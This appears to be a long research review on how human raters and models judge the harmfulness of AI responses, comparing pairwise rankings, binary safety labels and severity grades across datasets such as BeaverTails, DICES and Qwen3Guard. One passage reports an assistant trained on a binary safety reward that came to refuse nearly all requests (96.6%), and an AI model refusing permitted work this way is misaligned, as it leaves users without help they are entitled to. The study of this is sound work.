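Ties also explain part of the conflict here. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of responses, both by having it score each response from 0 to 100 and by having it compare the two directly. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so many responses tied. In 3,662 pairs, the scores were equal but a reference judgment favoured one response. When GPT-5 compared these pairs directly, it almost always picked a winner, with an accuracy of 78.5%.

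The difference was smaller when people judged images. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five annotators either compared or rated the same images. The researchers converted the ratings into comparisons for 612 pairs and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for converted ratings.

Disagreement on close pairs may not matter much for a ranking. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the pairs responsible for most of an AI judge's inconsistency are often the least important for recovering the overall order. Swapping two nearly identical responses does little harm to a leaderboard. But one of two close responses can be safe and the other unsafe, and mistaking one for the other could let the unsafe response through.

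### Reliable judgments can still be wrong

A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result, and *valid* if it measures what the researcher wants to know. A rater who always picks the shorter response is perfectly reliable, but their choices don't show which response is less harmful.

Thurstone's students placed all four sex offences above all the property offences in seriousness, but he claimed to measure only their judgments, and he accepted that these might be quite wrong by an objective standard.

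Comparisons can be less valid than ratings even when they are more reliable. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added features to AI responses that an AI judge favored but that didn't improve the responses' quality. Adding them reversed about 35% of the judge's comparisons but only 9% of its absolute scores. Such a bias can be consistent, so repeating the comparisons wouldn't reveal it. If the same thing happens with judgments of harm, a response that contains an insinuation but opens sympathetically could beat one that is less harmful but more abrupt.

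### How comparison changes the judgment

Seeing two items together can also change what people pay attention to. Psychologists call judging items side by side *joint evaluation* and judging one alone *separate evaluation*. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) reports an experiment in which students said how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those who saw the smaller dictionary tended to offer more.

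Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. When students see the dictionaries side by side, they can compare the numbers of entries.

Hsee tested this with two candidates for a programming job. One had better grades, and the other had written 70 programs in the relevant language instead of 10. Students said they had a much clearer idea of what the grades meant than of what the number of programs meant. As Hsee predicted, students who saw only one candidate offered more if it was the one with better grades, while those who saw both tended to favour the more experienced one.

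Raters can probably judge some harmful qualities from a single response but judge others better by comparison. A rater with no training in chemistry can recognise an insult immediately but may not know whether a set of instructions is detailed enough to be dangerous. Seeing a vaguer version beside it would make the detail easier to notice. If so, absolute labels would give too much weight to offensive wording, and comparisons would correct some of that.

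Separate evaluation can also lead to plain mistakes. In a later study, Hsee (1998) found that when people saw only one set of dishes, they valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set that had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw both sets.

In moral cases it is less clear which judgment is the mistake. Hsee describes an earlier experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White in which people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. When they saw both offers together, most preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour over $500 each. When they saw one offer at a time, most rated the equal split more highly. Seeing both offers led people to give more weight to the extra $100 and less to fairness, so someone who cares about fairness could reasonably trust the separate ratings.

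*If You're Going to Do Wrong, At Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2018) studied the effect with versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway train is about to kill five people. In one version, flipping a switch diverts the train towards a bystander. In another, flipping the switch drops a person off a footbridge into the train's path. Both actions kill one person to save five. When people consider the cases separately, most approve of diverting the train but disapprove of dropping the person.

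When participants considered both cases together, they tended to reject this distinction. Some approved of both actions because they saved more lives, and others disapproved of both because they killed someone. Seeing the cases together therefore made individual participants more consistent, but it could push different participants towards opposite conclusions.

Barak-Corren and colleagues also made participants choose between two harmful actions. Participants preferred the one that saved more lives, even though it was more aversive. A participant who thought both actions were wrong still had to pick one, just as a rater must choose between two smears.

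These experiments matter for safety labels as well as for comparisons. If a rater labels the insinuation while the invented crimes are on the same screen, the label is partly a joint evaluation, and the insinuation may look acceptable because it is so much milder. Users normally see only one response, so a developer who wants to know how acceptable users would find it should collect the label before showing the rater another response.

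### Adding absolute judgments to a scale

Comparisons can't recover the *origin* of a scale. Thurstone solved this problem by putting zero at vagrancy, and *Comparative judgements as an alternative to ratings* (Bockenholt, 2004) presents three methods of dealing with it. Market researchers have the same problem with best-worst scaling. Orme (2009), in *Using Calibration Questions to Obtain Absolute Scaling in MaxDiff*, adds separate calibration questions to the survey to obtain an absolute scale.

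Only a few absolute judgments may be necessary. Suppose comparisons give the three responses to the rumour request harm scores of +2.33 for A, +0.33 for B and −2.67 for C, the constructive reply. These scores average zero and have the right distances between them. Raters then label B on its own, and 73% call it unsafe. Under the model that Safe RLHF uses for labels, this puts B one unit above the safety line. Adding 0.67 to every score therefore recovers the original scores of +3, +1 and −2. With labels from 100 raters, the shift would be uncertain by about 0.4 in either direction.

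Adding labels reintroduces the weaknesses of ratings, but these affect only one number, the shift applied to all three scores. If the raters had become desensitised and only 60% called B unsafe, all three scores would be about 0.6 too low. The order of the scores and the distances between them would stay the same, and a developer could correct the error by collecting new labels for B without repeating any comparisons.

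## Do raters agree more on which response is worse than on where unsafe begins?

A few safety labels can fix the zero point of a scale built from comparisons, but labels from different raters might put it somewhere else. One hypothesis is that people mostly agree on how to rank responses by harmfulness and disagree mainly about where in that ranking "unsafe" begins. If so, developers could collect comparisons from almost anyone but would have to choose carefully whose safety labels to use.

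The evidence supports the view that raters agree more on which response is worse than on where unsafe begins, provided the two responses are harmful in the same way but to different degrees. When the responses are almost equally harmful, or harmful in different ways, raters may agree more on the safety labels than on which response is worse.

### Same order, different lines

Suppose two raters rank ten responses identically from most to least harmful, but one labels the worst six unsafe and the other only the worst three. They agree on which response is worse in all 45 possible pairs. But they give the same label to only seven responses, because only the stricter rater calls the other three unsafe.

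| | Lenient rater: unsafe | Lenient rater: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict rater: unsafe** | 3 | 3 |
| **Strict rater: safe** | 0 | 4 |

Even 70% agreement overstates how well the labels match, because two people labelling at random would sometimes agree too. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the raters used each label just as often but assigned them at random. They would both say "unsafe" 18% of the time (0.6 × 0.3) and both say "safe" 28% of the time (0.4 × 0.7), so $p_e$ is 0.46. Kappa is therefore 0.24 divided by 0.54, or 0.44.

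A kappa of 0.44 is the highest that two raters with these totals can reach, so it doesn't show that the raters were careless.

The zero in the table is a better clue to whether the two raters rank responses in the same order. If two raters do, the strict one will call unsafe everything that the lenient one does. Researchers can therefore look for differences in ranking without collecting comparisons, by counting the responses that only the lenient rater calls unsafe.

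### Separating skill from strictness

Real raters also make random errors. Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to separate how well a person tells cases apart from how readily that person raises the alarm. Safe RLHF's model of labels needs only one extra number to do the same. If $t$ is a rater's own safety line and $h$ is a response's harm score, then

$$P(\text{the rater labels } y \text{ unsafe}) = \sigma\big(h(y) - t\big)$$

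In a comparison, $t$ cancels out, because $(h_A - t) - (h_B - t)$ equals $h_A - h_B$. The table shows the model's predictions for two raters who differ only in $t$, when one response has a harm score of +2 and the other −2.

| | Strict rater ($t = -1$) | Lenient rater ($t = +1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels the +2 response unsafe | 95% | 73% |
| Labels the −2 response unsafe | 27% | 5% |
| Picks the +2 response as more harmful | 98% | 98% |

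If the developer's threshold for "unsafe" is at zero, both raters give the wrong label 16% of the time on average. The strict rater's errors are mostly safe responses labeled unsafe, and the lenient rater's are mostly unsafe responses labeled safe.

We can recover both qualities from the labels by converting each percentage $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The strict rater's values are then 3 and −1, and the lenient rater's are 1 and −3. Each rater's two values differ by 4, so the raters tell the responses apart equally well. The averages are +1 for the strict rater and −1 for the lenient one, so their lines between safe and unsafe are 2 apart.

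Hiring more raters reduces the effect of random errors, but the threshold for "unsafe" will still be some average of the raters' individual thresholds. To get raters to use similar thresholds, a developer has to explain to them what "unsafe" means.

### Shared outrage, erratic awards

Some of the best human evidence comes from research on punitive damages, which American courts add to a victim's compensation to punish the wrongdoer. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) asked people eligible for jury service to judge personal injury cases. Participants largely agreed on how outrageous the defendant's actions were and how severe the punishment should be, but their dollar awards were much more erratic.

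Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade describe the study less technically in *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1997). They recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and wrote ten cases in which a customer sued a company. They combined individual answers by computer to estimate what different juries would decide. Simulated juries of only men, only women, only rich people or only poor people tended to rank the cases similarly.

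The dollar awards showed no such regularity. Sunstein (2024) illustrates this in *The outrage heuristic*, which looks back on the research. Participants rated outrage from zero ("completely acceptable") to six ("absolutely outrageous"), and a group that rated a case at four might award $500,000, $2 million or $10 million. He attributes this spread to the lack of a reference point. If one juror values each point of outrage at $100,000 and another at $1 million, they will rank every case identically but award sums ten times apart.

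Jurors can rank cases the same way but convert their outrage into different dollar amounts, much as raters can rank responses the same way but differ on where unsafe begins. But dollar awards have no upper limit, while a safety label has only two possible values, and guidelines usually describe both. According to Sunstein, people agree much more when a scale has an upper limit and descriptions of some of its points. Disagreement over dollar awards therefore probably overstates how much raters would disagree about labels.

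In a more relevant footnote, Sunstein and colleagues report that people agreed more on how to rank the cases than on the absolute numbers for outrage and punishment. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, and the finding doesn't depend on dollars. They also found that people who saw one case on its own tended to rate it near the middle of the scale, which made different cases harder to distinguish. A rater who labels one response at a time might have the same difficulty.

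All ten cases concerned harmful products, and the researchers left open whether people would agree as much about sexual harassment or racial discrimination. Exxon funded the study, and a large company has an interest in evidence that punitive awards are erratic, though the researchers state that Exxon was not responsible for their analysis. The agreement on how to order the cases fits Trynes's results for crimes in New Zealand.

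Raters could settle their differences by talking, but this might shift where they draw the line between safe and unsafe. In a later study that Sunstein describes, about 3,000 people first rated punishment privately from zero to eight, then discussed each case in groups of six until they agreed. The group's verdict was usually harsher than the median private rating when that median was four or more, and usually more lenient when it was below four. If raters of AI responses behaved the same way, discussion would make their labels more decisive without making them more accurate.

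### Experts and crowds

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) allows a similar analysis of conversations with AI. It contains 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. A group of 104 Americans of varied age, sex and ethnicity labelled the last reply in every conversation by answering 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A single "yes" was enough to label the reply unsafe. Separately, one safety expert labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the label.

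The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd's was "safe", and in 4% it was the other way round.

The experts called 26 percentage points more conversations unsafe than the crowd did, so the two groups would have disagreed on at least 26% of conversations even if they had ranked all 350 identically. That accounts for about three-quarters of the disagreement. The remaining 8 points must come from differences in ranking or from random error.

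The researchers aimed for a sample in which about half the conversations were unsafe. If the experts' labels split evenly, the crowd labeled as unsafe 40% of the conversations the experts called unsafe and 8% of those they called safe. In log-odds, these figures are −0.4 and −2.4. Their average of −1.4 indicates that the crowd was lenient about what counts as unsafe. The gap of 2.0 between them is half that of the two raters in the earlier example, so the crowd also had some trouble distinguishing the conversations the experts called unsafe from those they called safe.

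But the crowd's leniency may come partly from how the researchers combined the votes. If 45 of the 104 raters call a reply unsafe, the majority label is still "safe". A developer who labeled a reply unsafe whenever a third of raters called it unsafe would get stricter labels from the same votes.

The experts may also have objected to kinds of content that most of the crowd didn't consider unsafe. The questions covered political opinions and brand endorsements as well as dangerous advice. Someone who doesn't consider an endorsement harmful disagrees with the experts about what counts as harm, rather than about how harmful a response must be to count as unsafe.

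Aroyo and colleagues also measured agreement within racial and ethnic groups, and which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latino raters scored highest on a measure of inter-rater reliability, which usually corrects for chance agreement. White raters scored highest on the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. That share doesn't correct for chance, so a group that calls nearly everything safe can score highly without distinguishing good replies from bad ones.

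### Why raw percentages can mislead

Ji and colleagues report that crowdworkers labeling BeaverTails agreed on 81.68% of safety labels but only 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons. These figures seem at first to contradict the hypothesis that raters agree more on which response is worse than on where unsafe begins.

Agreement is still higher for the labels than for the comparisons after correcting for chance. Workers labelled 55.36% of the responses unsafe, so random labelling at that rate would produce agreement of about 51%, and kappa for the labels is about 0.63. For the comparisons, where chance agreement is 50%, kappa is about 0.22.

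As in Safe RLHF, workers had to follow the visible safety labels when ranking responses, which gave the comparisons an advantage. Agreement on the comparisons would probably have been even lower without the pairs that these labels settled.

However, comparisons and labels can differ greatly in difficulty. The next table uses the same model of raters but sets every rater's safety line at zero. It shows how often two raters would agree about a pair of responses.

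| Harm scores | Agree on which is worse | Agree on the second response's label |
|---|---|---|
| +3 and +3 | 50% | 91% |
| +3 and 0 | 91% | 50% |

As with Safe RLHF's cost model, raters can easily label two equally vicious rumours as unsafe but struggle to rank them. If the second response is instead exactly on the safety line, raters can easily tell that the first is worse but struggle to label the second. A dataset can therefore make either comparisons or labels look more reliable, depending on which responses it contains.

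BeaverTails probably contains many hard comparisons, because both responses to each prompt came from the same model, which had no safety training, and would often have been similarly harmful. Pairs like these could also help explain the 66.53% agreement on harmlessness comparisons that Dai and colleagues reported, and why Meta's reward model correctly ranked only about 60% of the pairs in which both responses were unsafe.

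The 81.68% figure has a similar problem. Some responses are so plainly safe or unsafe that raters who draw the line in quite different places would still label them the same way. The overall rate doesn't show how often raters agree on borderline responses, which are the ones that would test the hypothesis.

### Labels under another written policy

A written policy can help raters agree on where unsafe begins. In *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026), three annotators labelled responses to nine kinds of jailbreak under the safety policy of MLCommons, an industry consortium, with a kappa of 0.786. This shows that people can agree closely on safety labels, but it doesn't prove that the policy raised agreement, because the responses differed from those in BeaverTails.

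A different policy can still produce different labels. In CourtGuard, one AI agent argues that a response breaks a written policy, another defends the response, and a third labels it safe, borderline or unsafe. Suleymanov and colleagues examined cases where CourtGuard had flagged a violation or otherwise disagreed with the label in an existing dataset. They changed the label only if all three human auditors agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning.

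For PKU-SafeRLHF, most of the changes involved borderline responses that presented facts neutrally but could still help someone do harm. The dataset's annotators had asked whether the response neutralised the risk in the request, while the auditors applied a stricter test of whether it enabled harm. Suleymanov and colleagues say the changes reflect systematic differences between the two standards, not random noise.

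The auditors changed 14.67% of the labels in their BeaverTails sample, and in their published examples they were more lenient than the original annotators. One response explained that foxglove is a garden plant with medical uses and can be toxic in large amounts. Another gave statistics on the sex and ethnicity of taxi drivers. The original annotators had labelled both unsafe, and the auditors relabelled them safe.

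New labels can also change a safety classifier's measured accuracy. WildGuard's accuracy on the BeaverTails sample rose from 80% to 89% after the audit, although the classifier hadn't changed.

The audit can't show how many labels would change if people reviewed every response under the new policy. It focused on labels that CourtGuard disputed, so errors that CourtGuard shared with the original annotators could remain. The auditors also judged CourtGuard's reasoning, which may have persuaded them to accept some changes they wouldn't have made on their own.

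The auditors also did not repeat any comparisons. If a new policy only makes the threshold for unsafe stricter, the old comparisons remain valid and the developer only needs new labels. If it changes which kinds of harm count, some of the comparisons will be out of date too. For example, raters might judge the foxglove response worse than a slightly rude one under a policy that treats any mention of poison as dangerous, but better under a policy that allows factual warnings.

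### When the harms are different in kind

The hypothesis assumes that raters can place every response on one scale of harm. This is reasonable for invented crimes (A) and an insinuation (B), since both damage a colleague's reputation and A damages it more. But if one response reveals the colleague's home address and another mocks his religion, a rater who worries about stalking would call the first worse, and one who worries about bigotry might choose the second.

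Both raters could still label both responses unsafe. One kind of risk is enough for an unsafe label in BeaverTails, so raters have to weigh a breach of privacy against an insult only when they rank the two responses. This may be another reason workers agreed more on the labels than on the harmlessness comparisons, though Ji and colleagues don't report agreement separately for pairs with different kinds of harm.

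The punitive damages research provides little evidence that raters would agree when comparing different kinds of harm, because all of its cases were of one kind. Sunstein argues that outrage depends on the category of wrongdoing, and that people compare a case mainly with others like it. As a result, their decisions about cases in different categories may be ones they would reject if they saw those decisions together. Two raters could agree on how to rank privacy violations and how to rank religious insults, yet disagree about nearly every pair that contains one of each.

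Guidelines could settle such disputes by ranking the categories, but the ranking would then reflect the developer's priorities, just as a written definition of "unsafe" does. When workers interpret "harmless" for themselves, as Bai and colleagues' workers mostly did, comparisons cancel out differences in how strict the workers are, but not differences in which harms they consider worse.

### Asking the same raters both questions

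Testing the hypothesis properly requires the same raters to label and compare the same responses. Elhassan and colleagues' clinicians and NVIDIA's annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference came close, as they rated and compared the same answers, but neither group compared them for harm alone. Both teams studied how well the ratings matched the comparisons, which doesn't show whether different raters ranked responses by harm in the same order but disagreed on where unsafe begins.

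A direct test would have each rater label responses one at a time, then compare them in pairs some days later. Researchers would first fit a model in which all raters share one set of harm scores and one safety threshold. They would then give each rater a separate threshold and measure how much better the model predicted held-out labels. Letting the harm scores vary by rater as well would show how much raters disagreed about order. The responses would need to include near-ties, cases close to the threshold and pairs with different kinds of harm.

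Researchers could already run part of this test on the DICES data, because all 104 raters labelled all 350 conversations. For any two raters, they could count the conversations that only the more lenient one called unsafe. If there were few, the raters would differ mainly in strictness. A large number would mean that they also disagreed about which conversations were worse, or that they made random errors. Repeated labels from the same raters would help to distinguish between these two explanations.

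## What do graded severity labels add?

A severity label combines a safety label with a rough ranking. A rater who grades the invented crimes (response A) as a moderate harm and the insinuation (response B) as a minor one has judged that both responses are unsafe and that A is worse.

Severity grades also allow responses to different prompts to be compared. In pairwise comparisons, raters compare responses to the same prompt, so they never compare a rumour about a colleague with instructions for attacking a power grid. A binary safety label marks both as unsafe. Grading the rumour as moderate and the instructions as severe would rank the instructions as more harmful, provided that raters apply the grades consistently across both kinds of harm.

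### The three levels in PKU-SafeRLHF

Ji and colleagues defined each severity level in PKU-SafeRLHF by the damage a response could lead to and what it would take to recover. They drew on film, television and video game ratings, American emergency planning, and Anthropic's policy for managing dangerous models.

| Level | Damage | What recovery takes |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort to a person or a small, limited effect on society, without breaking the law | Simple personal measures |
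| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, even death; possibly illegal and hard to undo quickly, but usually without severe long-term consequences | Help from government or professionals |
| Severe | Harm to groups, such as mass casualties or large economic losses, with far-reaching effects | National or international resources |

By these criteria, B is probably a minor harm, because the colleague could clear up a vague insinuation by talking to people. A is probably moderate, because false accusations of crime could get someone fired and require a lawyer to resolve. Neither can be severe, because each targets only one person.

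The guidelines also give examples for each kind of harm, and these point to a different grade for A. Under insulting behaviour, which includes defamation, a verbal attack on someone is minor, while the moderate examples involve insults made against a group or by a group. Under psychological harm, causing a person long-term anxiety or depression is moderate. An annotator's grade for A could therefore depend on which kind of harm they have in mind.

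Three severity levels are also too coarse to replace comparisons. Under the guidelines, two responses with the same grade still differ in safety, and annotators must rank them unless their content is nearly identical.

### How well can a model predict the grade?

Ji and colleagues used these labels to train a *moderator*, a model that checks a request and its response together. It correctly classified 93% of test examples as safe or unsafe, and 85% when it also had to give the severity.

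The overall figures hide large differences between the levels, which the *F1 score* brings out. It combines the moderator's precision and recall at each level:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A score of 1 is perfect, and a model must do well on both measures to score well. The last column of the table estimates how common each level was in the test, based on the precision, recall and false positive rate.

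| Level | Precision | Recall | F1 | Estimated share of test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 3% |
| Moderate | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 21% |
| Severe | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 9% |

Minor harm may be the hardest level partly because it borders the safe category, so a small error can label an unsafe response as safe. A level's position on the scale can't fully explain the scores, because moderate harm has a neighbour on each side and still has the highest F1 score, while severe harm has only one neighbour and scores lower.

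The moderator scores higher on the more common severity levels. In 1,000 test examples, about 26 would be minor harms. The moderator would find 12 of them and wrongly label 11 other examples as minor, even though those 11 are only about 1% of the remaining examples. It probably also had few minor harms in its training data. The estimated share of each level is rough, because the same calculation for the safe-or-unsafe test gives 45% unsafe examples, more than the three levels combined.

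F1 also counts every wrong grade equally. A filter that blocks all unsafe responses still blocks a minor harm that the moderator grades as moderate, but it lets the response through if the moderator grades the harm as safe. Ji and colleagues don't report how often each mistake occurred.

A model may be able to score responses on a graded scale without being trained on grades. In a separate test, Ji and colleagues had people grade the safety of responses, with grades of 3 or lower counting as unsafe. They compared these grades with scores from their cost model, which was trained only on comparisons and safety labels. The scores followed the human grades closely, and the model's cutoff between safe and unsafe, a cost of zero, fell between grades 3 and 4, matching the human cutoff.

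### Scales that measure something else

Other graded scales measure different things. After red-teaming conversations, Anthropic collected ratings from 0 to 4 of how successful each attack was. A worker who set out to get a crude insult and got one could enter a 4, while one who wanted a bomb recipe and got half of it might enter a 2.

People often disagreed about these ratings. According to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, and agreement among the three reviewers and the original worker gave a kappa of 0.32. Reducing the scale to success (3 or 4) and failure raised kappa to 0.49, and also excluding the original worker raised it to 0.55. Part of the rise occurs because this version of kappa treats a disagreement between 3 and 4 the same as one between 0 and 4.

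The same researchers had workers rate directly how harmful the responses were, which is closer to a severity label. The researchers saw no clear signal in the ratings and didn't report them.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, a family of models that check requests and responses, has a level called "controversial" between safe and unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines it as content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which policy applies. To find such content, the developers split their training data in half. They trained a strict and a lenient model on each half by varying the mix of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair of models then labelled the other half, and the developers marked an example controversial when the two models disagreed.

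"Controversial" means close to the line between safe and unsafe, not mildly harmful. Everyone might agree that a petty insult is unsafe but minor, while a frank answer about a dangerous drug could be controversial even though any harm would be serious.

Qwen3Guard has an extra level, "controversial", which users can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On OpenAI's moderation test for user requests, which has fairly permissive labels, one version's F1 score rose from 70.2 without the extra level to 80.2 with it in loose mode. On Aegis, which has stricter labels, the score rose from 86.1 to 90.9 in strict mode. On both tests, the other mode scored lower than having no extra level, so the benefit depends on choosing the right mode. Gains in classifying responses were mostly smaller, such as from 86.0 to 86.6 on BeaverTails.

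### Does the response make things worse?

Because a grade isn't tied to one prompt, researchers can grade the user's request and the assistant's response on the same scale. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) did this for 1,250 prompts that annotators at Microsoft wrote to cover hate, sex, violence and self-harm. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each prompt with content filters switched off. Annotators graded prompts and responses separately as safe, low, medium or high in each category, and the researchers compared each prompt's highest grade with its response's highest grade.

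They report that 61% of responses reduced the harm, 36% kept it at the same level and 3% raised it. The 36% sounds worse than it is, as their other figures show:

| Prompt | Response less harmful | Same level | Response more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (396) | Not possible | 364 | 32 |
| Harmful (854) | 763 | 83 | 8 |
| All (1,250) | 763 | 447 | 40 |

Most of the responses at the same level were safe answers to safe prompts. Among harmful prompts, 89.3% of responses reduced the harm.

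Simple safety labels would have captured most of these reductions. In 745 of the 763, the response was safe, and in the other 18 it was milder than the prompt but still harmful. The grades helped in the 109 cases where both prompt and response were harmful, separating those 18 milder responses from 83 that were equally severe and 8 that were more severe. A less cautious model would produce more such cases, so researchers would learn more about it from grades.

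Hu and colleagues also had GPT-5 grade the same texts. Its F1 score for telling harmful from safe was 0.87 on prompts but only 0.31 on responses, few of which were harmful. Of its 329 errors on responses, 233 were safe responses it labeled harmful and 76 were harmful responses it labeled safe. In only 20 did it detect the harm but assign the wrong level, but those were more than a quarter of the 70 harmful responses it detected.

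### Training on several cut points

Safe RLHF's cost model has one cut point, at zero, between safe and unsafe. A model for severity labels needs three. If $h$ is a response's harm score and $t_1 < t_2 < t_3$ are the points where minor, moderate and severe harm begin, then

$$P(\text{grade is at least } k) = \sigma(h - t_k)$$

Statisticians call this an *ordinal model*. The probability of one particular grade is the difference between two neighbouring values. Suppose the cut points are 0, 2 and 5. For the invented crimes, the insinuation and the constructive reply (response C), the model predicts:

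| Response | Harm score | Safe | Minor | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | 5% | 22% | 61% | 12% |
| B | +1 | 27% | 46% | 25% | 2% |
| C | −2 | 88% | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |

Training would minimise the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the rater's grade, and could fit $t_2$ and $t_3$ along with the scores. The first cut point can stay at zero, so positive scores still mean unsafe.

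The extra cut points limit a score from both sides. The label "unsafe" always pushes B's score up, however high it already is, but the label "minor" pushes it toward 1 because 1 is halfway between the two cut points. Adding a ranking loss would separate responses within a grade.

Ji and colleagues didn't use their severity labels to train their cost model, so the improvements in their assistants aren't evidence that grades help.

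Grades could also help with prompts where every response is unsafe. In one Qwen3Guard experiment, an assistant received a reward of 1 for a safe response and 0 for a controversial or unsafe one. Training excluded every prompt for which eight sampled responses were all safe or all unsafe, because identical rewards give the assistant nothing to learn from. If some of the unsafe responses to a prompt were less severe than others, a graded reward would have distinguished them.

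The assistant trained on that reward became almost perfectly safe by refusing nearly everything. Its refusal rate outside its reasoning mode rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. A second reward put responses into tiers: an unsafe response scored at most −10, a refusal scored at most −5, and any other response received its helpfulness score. With this reward, refusals fell to 5.3%, and the share of safe responses was 86.5%, up from 47.5% before training. The tiers rank refusals against helpful answers but don't grade degrees of harm, so this reward doesn't test severity labels.

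### Margins without human graders

A developer can instead turn the difference between two grades into a margin, like the ones Llama 2 based on preference strengths. SafeDPO's margin wouldn't apply to A and B, because both are unsafe, but a margin based on severity would.

Human grades are expensive, so Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LEGEND*, estimated margins from a language model's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers it uses to represent text. They took harmful questions from a public collection, had a model without safety training answer them, and produced a refusal to each question from a template. They then averaged the differences between the embeddings of the refusals and of the harmful answers, and scaled the average to length 1. The result is a direction $v$ in the model's internal space that should correspond to safety.

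For a new pair, the margin is the distance between the two responses along that direction:

$$\mu = \big(e(x, y_w) - e(x, y_l)\big) \cdot v$$

Here $e(x, y)$ is the embedding of a prompt with a response, $y_w$ is the less harmful response, and $y_l$ is the other. The researchers sorted these values into bins of equal size because small differences were mostly noise. With three bins, the margins were 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the researchers used them in the ranking loss as in Llama 2.

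On Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and data from Safe RLHF, the margins raised reward models' accuracy by about 2% and the win rate of the responses those models selected by about 10%. An earlier automatic method, which trains several reward models and averages their score differences, took 11 times as long to produce margins and gave similar or slightly worse results.

It is less clear what the direction measures. It comes from contrasting refusals with compliance, so it may detect how much a response resembles a refusal. A and B both comply, and the distance between them along this direction might be a poor measure of how much worse the invented crimes are. Equal-sized bins also give a third of the pairs the largest margin, even if every pair in the dataset is close.

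Later work has put severity into the training data. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) tested whether models could order responses by how seriously they violate written guidelines. Its own model did best by a wide margin, and experiments that removed parts of the method indicated that the gain came mainly from added examples of differing severity. Many of the test pairs came from the same procedure as those examples, and the paper doesn't claim that this ability carries over to pairs made in another way.

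### Are the steps equal?

Raters supply only the order of the severity grades, so an average depends on the numbers assigned to them. Suppose that, in 1,000 responses each, one assistant gives 30 with minor harm and another gives 5 with severe harm. If the three grades count as 1, 2 and 3, the totals are 30 and 15, and the second assistant looks safer. If they count as 1, 10 and 100, the totals are 30 and 500, and the first looks far safer.

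An ordinal model doesn't assume equal steps between grades, but the distances it estimates reflect how consistently raters tell the grades apart. If raters never confuse moderate with severe harm, the model will put the two far apart, even if they think the difference in harm is small.

A developer who only needs a rule for each grade doesn't have to decide how many minor harms equal a severe one. For example, a filter could add a warning to content graded as a minor harm and block anything graded as more severe.

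### Different kinds of harm on one scale

The severity levels in PKU-SafeRLHF are hard to compare across kinds of harm. Copyright violations have no severe level, and human trafficking has no minor one. The examples of moderate harm include both a business being sued for using unlicensed music and violence that kills one person. A cost model trained on these grades might learn to score a guide to pirating music and a plan for a murder about the same.

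Scales can also differ in what they grade. PKU-SafeRLHF grades severity by consequences, while the scale that Hu and colleagues took from Microsoft's content filter depends heavily on how detailed the content is. In their data, a response to a prompt about the thumbscrew, an early modern torture instrument, explained how it crushed people's fingers, and annotators graded it as medium violence. Another response gave safety advice for sexual bondage, such as keeping the airway clear, and they graded it high because the instructions were detailed. Judged by its likely consequences, that advice might be less harmful than a vaguer answer. *BingoGuard* (2025) uses a scale from level 0 to level 4, and its level 2 may not match "moderate" on another scale.

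For their main results, Hu and colleagues take the highest grade across categories, which can hide a change in the kind of harm. If a request contains highly violent material and the response replaces it with equally severe hate speech, the severity counts as unchanged.

### Is minor harm tolerable?

In PKU-SafeRLHF, every minor harm counts as unsafe, even though the word "minor" suggests a harm that a developer could let pass. In one example from the annotation guidelines, a user asks how to use force to punish a schoolmate, Jimmy. The response suggests luring him into a secluded alley and beating him with an iron rod until he gives in. The guidelines grade this as minor because they consider the injuries unlikely to threaten his life.

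Grading the plan as minor conflicts with the guidelines, which exclude anything illegal from minor harm and give the small injuries and scrapes of daily life as their example of minor physical harm. Another annotator could reasonably grade the plan as moderate. Under the published grade, a developer who allowed all minor harms because an insinuation seemed tolerable would also allow the beating.

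## Do people judge moral acceptability as a threshold or by degree?

A developer can't tell from a severity grade such as "minor" whether an assistant may cause the harm. People can ask whether an act is permitted, how wrong it is, or whether it is the least bad option, and the answers often differ. In experiments, people rate wrongness by degree and also say that some acts should never be done. But they often change which acts they rule out when the alternatives, the stakes or the question changes.

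### When the lesser wrong is permitted

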